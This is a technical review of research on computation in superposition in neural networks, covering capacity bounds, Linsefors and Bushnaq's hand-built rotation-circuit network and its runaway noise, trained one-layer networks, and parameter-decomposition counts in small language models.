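Adler and Shavit do prove a limit of nearly this size. They consider a network whose parameters determine which of many tasks it performs, such as outputting m′ logical ANDs in a particular order. There are m′! possible orders, so the parameters need about m′ log m′ bits to specify one. The bound has the same form even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

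They also give a construction that comes close to this limit. It reads features by averaging over several neurons, much as Linsefors and Bushnaq do, and then uses thresholds to remove the errors completely, so it works at any depth. But with v active features, the required width grows by a factor of about v × 2ᵛ, so going from 2 to 10 active features makes the network about 1,280 times as wide. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's formula, the width for a given number of circuits grows only in proportion to z, so going from 2 to 10 makes the network five times as wide.

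The lower bound applies to networks that must be able to perform any task in a large family. Shi and colleagues note that a single fixed task can need far fewer neurons. For example, Hänni and colleagues' network that computes every pairwise AND of its inputs is narrower than the bound would allow, because its list of outputs is fixed and the parameters don't have to specify it.

Arbitrary small circuits have a corresponding limit because together they can't contain more information than the large network's parameters. If all the weights are independent and have the same precision, T can't exceed D²/d². Linsefors and Bushnaq's result falls short of this limit by a factor of z² and the logarithms.

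When only one circuit is active, a different design removes the remaining gap. In *Block structured computation in superposition*, Alex Gibson divides the layer into D/d blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks. The signal moves back and forth between the two blocks through weights that only that circuit uses. The input includes a code for the pair, which the network uses to switch off every other block with a large negative bias. There are D²/d² ordered pairs, so the network can fit D²/d² circuits with no error. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, this gives 62,500 circuits in a network 1,258 neurons wide, with two more layers than the circuits have. Gibson tested a one-layer version of a similar design with 16,384 circuits.

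The design doesn't extend directly to several active circuits. One commenter also objected that the set-up lets the builder hide information about the circuits in how their inputs enter the network, which the parameter count doesn't cover. Gibson agreed that this was a good argument against the set-up. He suggested considering only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width, but called this a hacky fix.

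## What hand-built and trained networks show

*Rotations in superposition*, which Linsefors and Bushnaq published in December 2025, tests their construction on a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. They set the weights by formula, without training, so that the network would run 557 small circuits of four neurons each. Each neuron in a small circuit had six copies in the large network.

### Circuits that rotate a vector

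Each circuit holds a vector of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and rotates it at every layer by an angle θ picked at random for that circuit. The layers run from 0 to 5, so an input goes through five rotations. A plain rotation would not tolerate noise when the circuit is idle, because it turns a small error into an equally large error in another direction. Each circuit therefore also carries an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is idle. The new first coordinate is

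ReLU(cos θ · x₁ − sin θ · x₂ + 2α − 1) − α,

and the second has the same form. If α is 1, the ReLU receives the rotated coordinate plus 1, which is never negative for a vector of length 1. Subtracting α then leaves the rotated coordinate. If α and the vector are both 0, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, and small errors don't change that.

The circuit also has to pass α on to the next layer. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, and it would remove small errors in idle circuits. In an active circuit, however, it would double any error at each layer, so an error of 0.05 would grow to 0.8 after four layers. The circuit uses two neurons instead:

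ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This step function is 0 when α is at most 0.25 and 1 when α is at least 0.75, so it removes small errors in α near 0 and 1. It uses two of the circuit's four neurons, and the other two hold the vector.

These circuits violate the assumption that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Their rotation angles differ, but the weights that handle the on-indicator are the same in all 557 circuits, so the leaks between circuits add up instead of cancelling. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and a remainder. They embedded the remainder, which contains the rotation, as before. They put the average into a separate matrix, which has a positive weight between two large neurons if any circuit connects them and a small negative weight otherwise. They chose the negative weight so that the leaks average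 out to zero.

The new embedding requires all circuits to have the same biases in a given layer. If their biases have the same sign, rescaling the circuits can make them equal. If the signs differ, the circuits may need up to twice as many neurons, so fewer circuits fit in the network.

The rotations do meet the requirement that active circuits must not amplify errors, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length or the length of any error in it.

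### How many rotations worked

The input vectors have length 1 and mean zero, so always guessing zero gives an error of 1. A circuit is useful only if its error is below that. Linsefors and Bushnaq ran the network once for each of the 557 circuits with one circuit active, and on 55,700 random combinations with two or three active. The predicted errors in the table come from putting the network's values into their refined formula, which includes some smaller terms they had left out in June.

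| Active circuits | Predicted mean squared error, rotation 1 | Predicted mean squared error, rotation 5 | Rotations where the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations where every circuit did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | first 4 | first 2 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.47 | first 3 | first 1 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.91 | first 3 | none |

According to the formula, the average circuit should have beaten guessing in all five rotations, even with three circuits active. The largest discrepancy was with only one circuit active, when the mean squared error at the fifth rotation was at least 1, more than thirty times the prediction.

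The failures at the first rotation have a simpler cause, which follows from the weights. If two active circuits share neurons, each receives a sixth of what the other writes there. This leak is mostly the on-indicator and can shift the vector by up to 0.64. It takes two such leaks to push the error past 1, and a circuit has about a 2 per cent chance of sharing neurons with both of the other active circuits.

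The results are also somewhat weaker than the number of rotations suggests. The builder applies each circuit's first weight matrix before the input enters the network, so the large network's own weights perform only the second and later rotations. With two active circuits, only the first rotation worked for every circuit, and the network's weights did not perform it. The random sample also covered only about 0.2 per cent of the 28.6 million possible sets of three circuits, and Linsefors and Bushnaq note that the worst errors were still fluctuating a little as they added samples.

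### Runaway noise

The formula assumes that neurons used only by idle circuits stay off. Linsefors and Bushnaq counted the active neurons at each layer and found that in many settings this assumption failed. Errors switched on neurons that should have been off, and those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. They call this a "seizure", a term suggested by the LessWrong user Gurkenglas. Their predictions were mostly good while errors were small, but increasingly underestimated the errors as they grew.

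Linsefors and Bushnaq think the runaway noise starts in the on-indicators of idle circuits. An idle circuit that shares neurons with one active circuit reads an on-indicator of 1/6, below the step function's threshold of 0.25. But a large neuron serves about 13 circuits and has only one bias to suppress the leakage from all of them.

By a rough count, about a fifth of the neurons that serve only idle circuits switch on in the block with the weakest bias, although the formula assumes that none do. When one circuit is active, six neurons in the first block carry its signal. A neuron in the next layer that serves only idle circuits has a positive connection to each of the six with a probability of about 0.28, and in the block with the weakest bias, three such connections are enough to switch it on. Most of the neurons that switch on do so only weakly.

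Active circuits stay accurate for longer because interference affects both of their on-indicator neurons equally, so it cancels when the network subtracts one from the other. Their measured error was zero in the early layers, until noise elsewhere in the network became large enough to disrupt them too.

One remedy would be to store the on-indicators at the start and copy them from layer to layer instead of recomputing them. Linsefors and Bushnaq decided against this because they wanted to test a general method. They expect that in a real network, earlier computations determine which circuits later layers use. They also tried a design tailored to rotations and report broadly similar results, with a smaller constant factor in the average error.

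### How wide a network has to be

In the comments, Linsefors wrote that the theory does work when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, but that networks small enough for her laptop then have little room for superposition. With d = 4 and D = 1,000, her threshold implies a limit of fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit even if each had its own neurons. The test network had 557 circuits, which makes T(d/D)² about 0.0089.

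In general, the condition allows 0.004 × (D/d)² circuits, while giving each circuit its own neurons allows D/d. Sharing therefore multiplies capacity by 0.004 × D/d, so it helps only if D/d is above 250. For circuits of four neurons, sharing could double the capacity of a layer of 2,000 neurons and increase that of a layer of 10,000 tenfold. These figures assume that the threshold stays the same in wider networks. The true gain may be smaller, because the worst-case error also grows with the logarithm of the number of circuits.

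Alex Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, objects to noisy constructions for a related reason. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. Gibson argues that these constants are very large in neural networks, so any construction with noise in its middle layers will have bad constant factors, which formulas for very wide networks leave out. The rotation test supports this worry, since a real network of 1,000 neurons gained little even though the formula's scaling looked favourable.

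Gibson's alternative is the zero-error design described earlier, which works only when one circuit is active at a time. For more general cases, he looks for designs that usually work perfectly and otherwise fail completely, so that small errors never have to pass through a network.

The discussion under his post shows how much information a builder could hide in the inputs. Each circuit's input could carry a binary code containing that circuit's weights. The large network would then only need to be a general-purpose emulator that runs the circuit described by the code, and the number of circuits would no longer matter. A real network would have to store those weights somewhere. One suggestion was to fix the input format so that it contains only the circuit's input and a short code naming the circuit. Linsefors and Bushnaq also use the freedom to choose the inputs, but on a much smaller scale,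 when they apply the first weight matrices in advance.

### What the theory predicts for trained networks

In their June 2025 post, Linsefors and Bushnaq predicted that a network that computes in superposition over several layers will use only a small fraction of its neurons for each circuit. As in their construction, neurons that let in a circuit's signal also let in noise. Linsefors expects this of basically any such network. They had not investigated whether other operations in language models, such as layer normalisation and softmax, could remove noise differently.

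The prediction is consistent with neurons firing often. In the construction, one active circuit needs only 2.4 per cent of the neurons, whereas the neurons in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, are active about 20 per cent of the time. Linsefors and Bushnaq regard the low rate as a quirk of their design. The output of a pair of neurons computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat when x is below 0 or above 1, so the pair can suppress noise even while both neurons are firing. The on-indicator works the same way.

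The theory also implies that experiments with one layer of computation miss the most important source of noise, which first appears in the second layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest imitating it by adding noise to the inputs. Linsefors tried this in a preliminary experiment with one-layer networks, and their circuits connected sparsely to the neurons only when she added noise during training.

She calls this weak evidence. She trained the networks to minimise squared error and thinks this was probably the wrong objective, because the networks put two circuits on exactly the same neurons, which she does not count as computation in superposition.

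### One-layer networks

In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas found that his networks learned dense circuits rather than sparse ones. He trained networks with one layer of ReLU neurons to take 100 inputs, with three on at a time, and compute the logical AND of every pair. Each neuron ended up with a substantial weight on every input, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest.

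The network reads the AND of two inputs by comparing neurons that have a positive weight on both inputs, on only one, and on neither. When both inputs are on and the bias is 0.05, neurons with two positive weights output 0.25 and the others output zero. When only one input is on, the groups' outputs cancel if they are added and subtracted in the right proportions. Every neuron therefore contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. The networks used this dense solution even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron.

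Newgas estimates that the noise variance of the dense circuit is proportional to s²/D, where s is the number of active inputs. For the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues, it is proportional to s/√D, up to logarithms. Using more neurons makes each one noisier, but the network averages over many more of them, which lowers the overall noise when few inputs are active. Training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation across many neurons.

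This doesn't contradict the prediction, because Newgas gave his networks clean inputs and only one layer of computation. Training may also have contributed little to the first layer, since he found a similar pattern in how the network read out the ANDs when he froze that layer's weights at random values.

Two papers on a different task show how much depends on the training objective. In earlier work, a network with 50 neurons seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs, with lower error than it could get by handling 50 perfectly and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to the network's residual connection, which had accidentally mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others. The network was fitting this mixture. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing, up to a point, and disappeared when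 Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing. Shi and colleagues caution that these results come from single runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the residual connection and changed the objective. When trained on squared error, their network still learned half of the inputs and ignored the others, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, as they report in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring an input greatly increases the loss. All the other exponents above 2 that they tried had the same effect.

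In the resulting network, only five to seven of the 50 neurons respond strongly to any one input, and a typical neuron responds to about 11 inputs. The hand-built rotation network is similar, with 6 copies of each small neuron and about 13 circuits per large neuron. To check that the choice of neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the one for the second input in every case. The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81 per cent of the correct value, which reduces leaks into inactive outputs but adds a small error to active ones.

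This is the closest match to the construction so far, but it only partly supports the reasoning behind the construction. The network had clean inputs and a single layer, so noise from earlier layers can't explain why it became sparse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether the same solution appears in deeper networks. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) found similar sparse codes in another one-layer network, which had to identify the active items in a large vocabulary.

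Training can also produce shortcuts that neither theory nor sparse codes would suggest. In *Computation in superposition*, a network classifies whether a first name and a last name together belong to a famous person. Some pairs of its neurons give each famous person's first name a score and the last name the opposite score. The scores cancel when both names belong to the same famous person, while any other combination leaves a remainder that makes one of the two neurons push the output toward "not famous". Two neurons can cover many names this way because the task has a structure that independent circuits lack.

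### Language models

If independent circuits use so much of a network's capacity, it is unclear how language models can memorise so many facts. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively suggest that the circuits for recalling facts may be shallow, which gives errors fewer layers to build up in. They also suggest that many facts may share a circuit. For example, the Eiffel Tower's location and the capital of France are both "Paris", so a model can use the same neurons to produce both answers.

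Bushnaq adds very early results from parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and finding those that matter on each input. A rank-1 piece reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. In models like GPT-2 Small, he rarely finds more rank-1 pieces than there are neurons in a layer. He doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. If he is right, interpretability researchers would have far fewer circuits to understand than that limit allows.

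A more complete decomposition of another small model gives similar evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer and found 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 rank-1 pieces in the four layers. Each count covers all six weight matrices in a layer, which together contain about 7 million weights. Allowing the method up to four times as many pieces did not increase the number it used.

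The decomposition is imperfect, so the true number could be higher. When the researchers randomly weakened pieces that the method had marked as unnecessary for a given input, the model performed only as well as the original had after 27 per cent of its training. A commenter on the announcement asked whether the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few words of text, since important circuits may be active much more often.

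The model may also be too narrow to gain much from superposition. If Linsefors's threshold applied to it, a layer of 3,072 neurons could hold about 2,400 four-neuron circuits, compared with 768 if no circuits shared neurons. Bushnaq expects much wider models to have more circuits per neuron.
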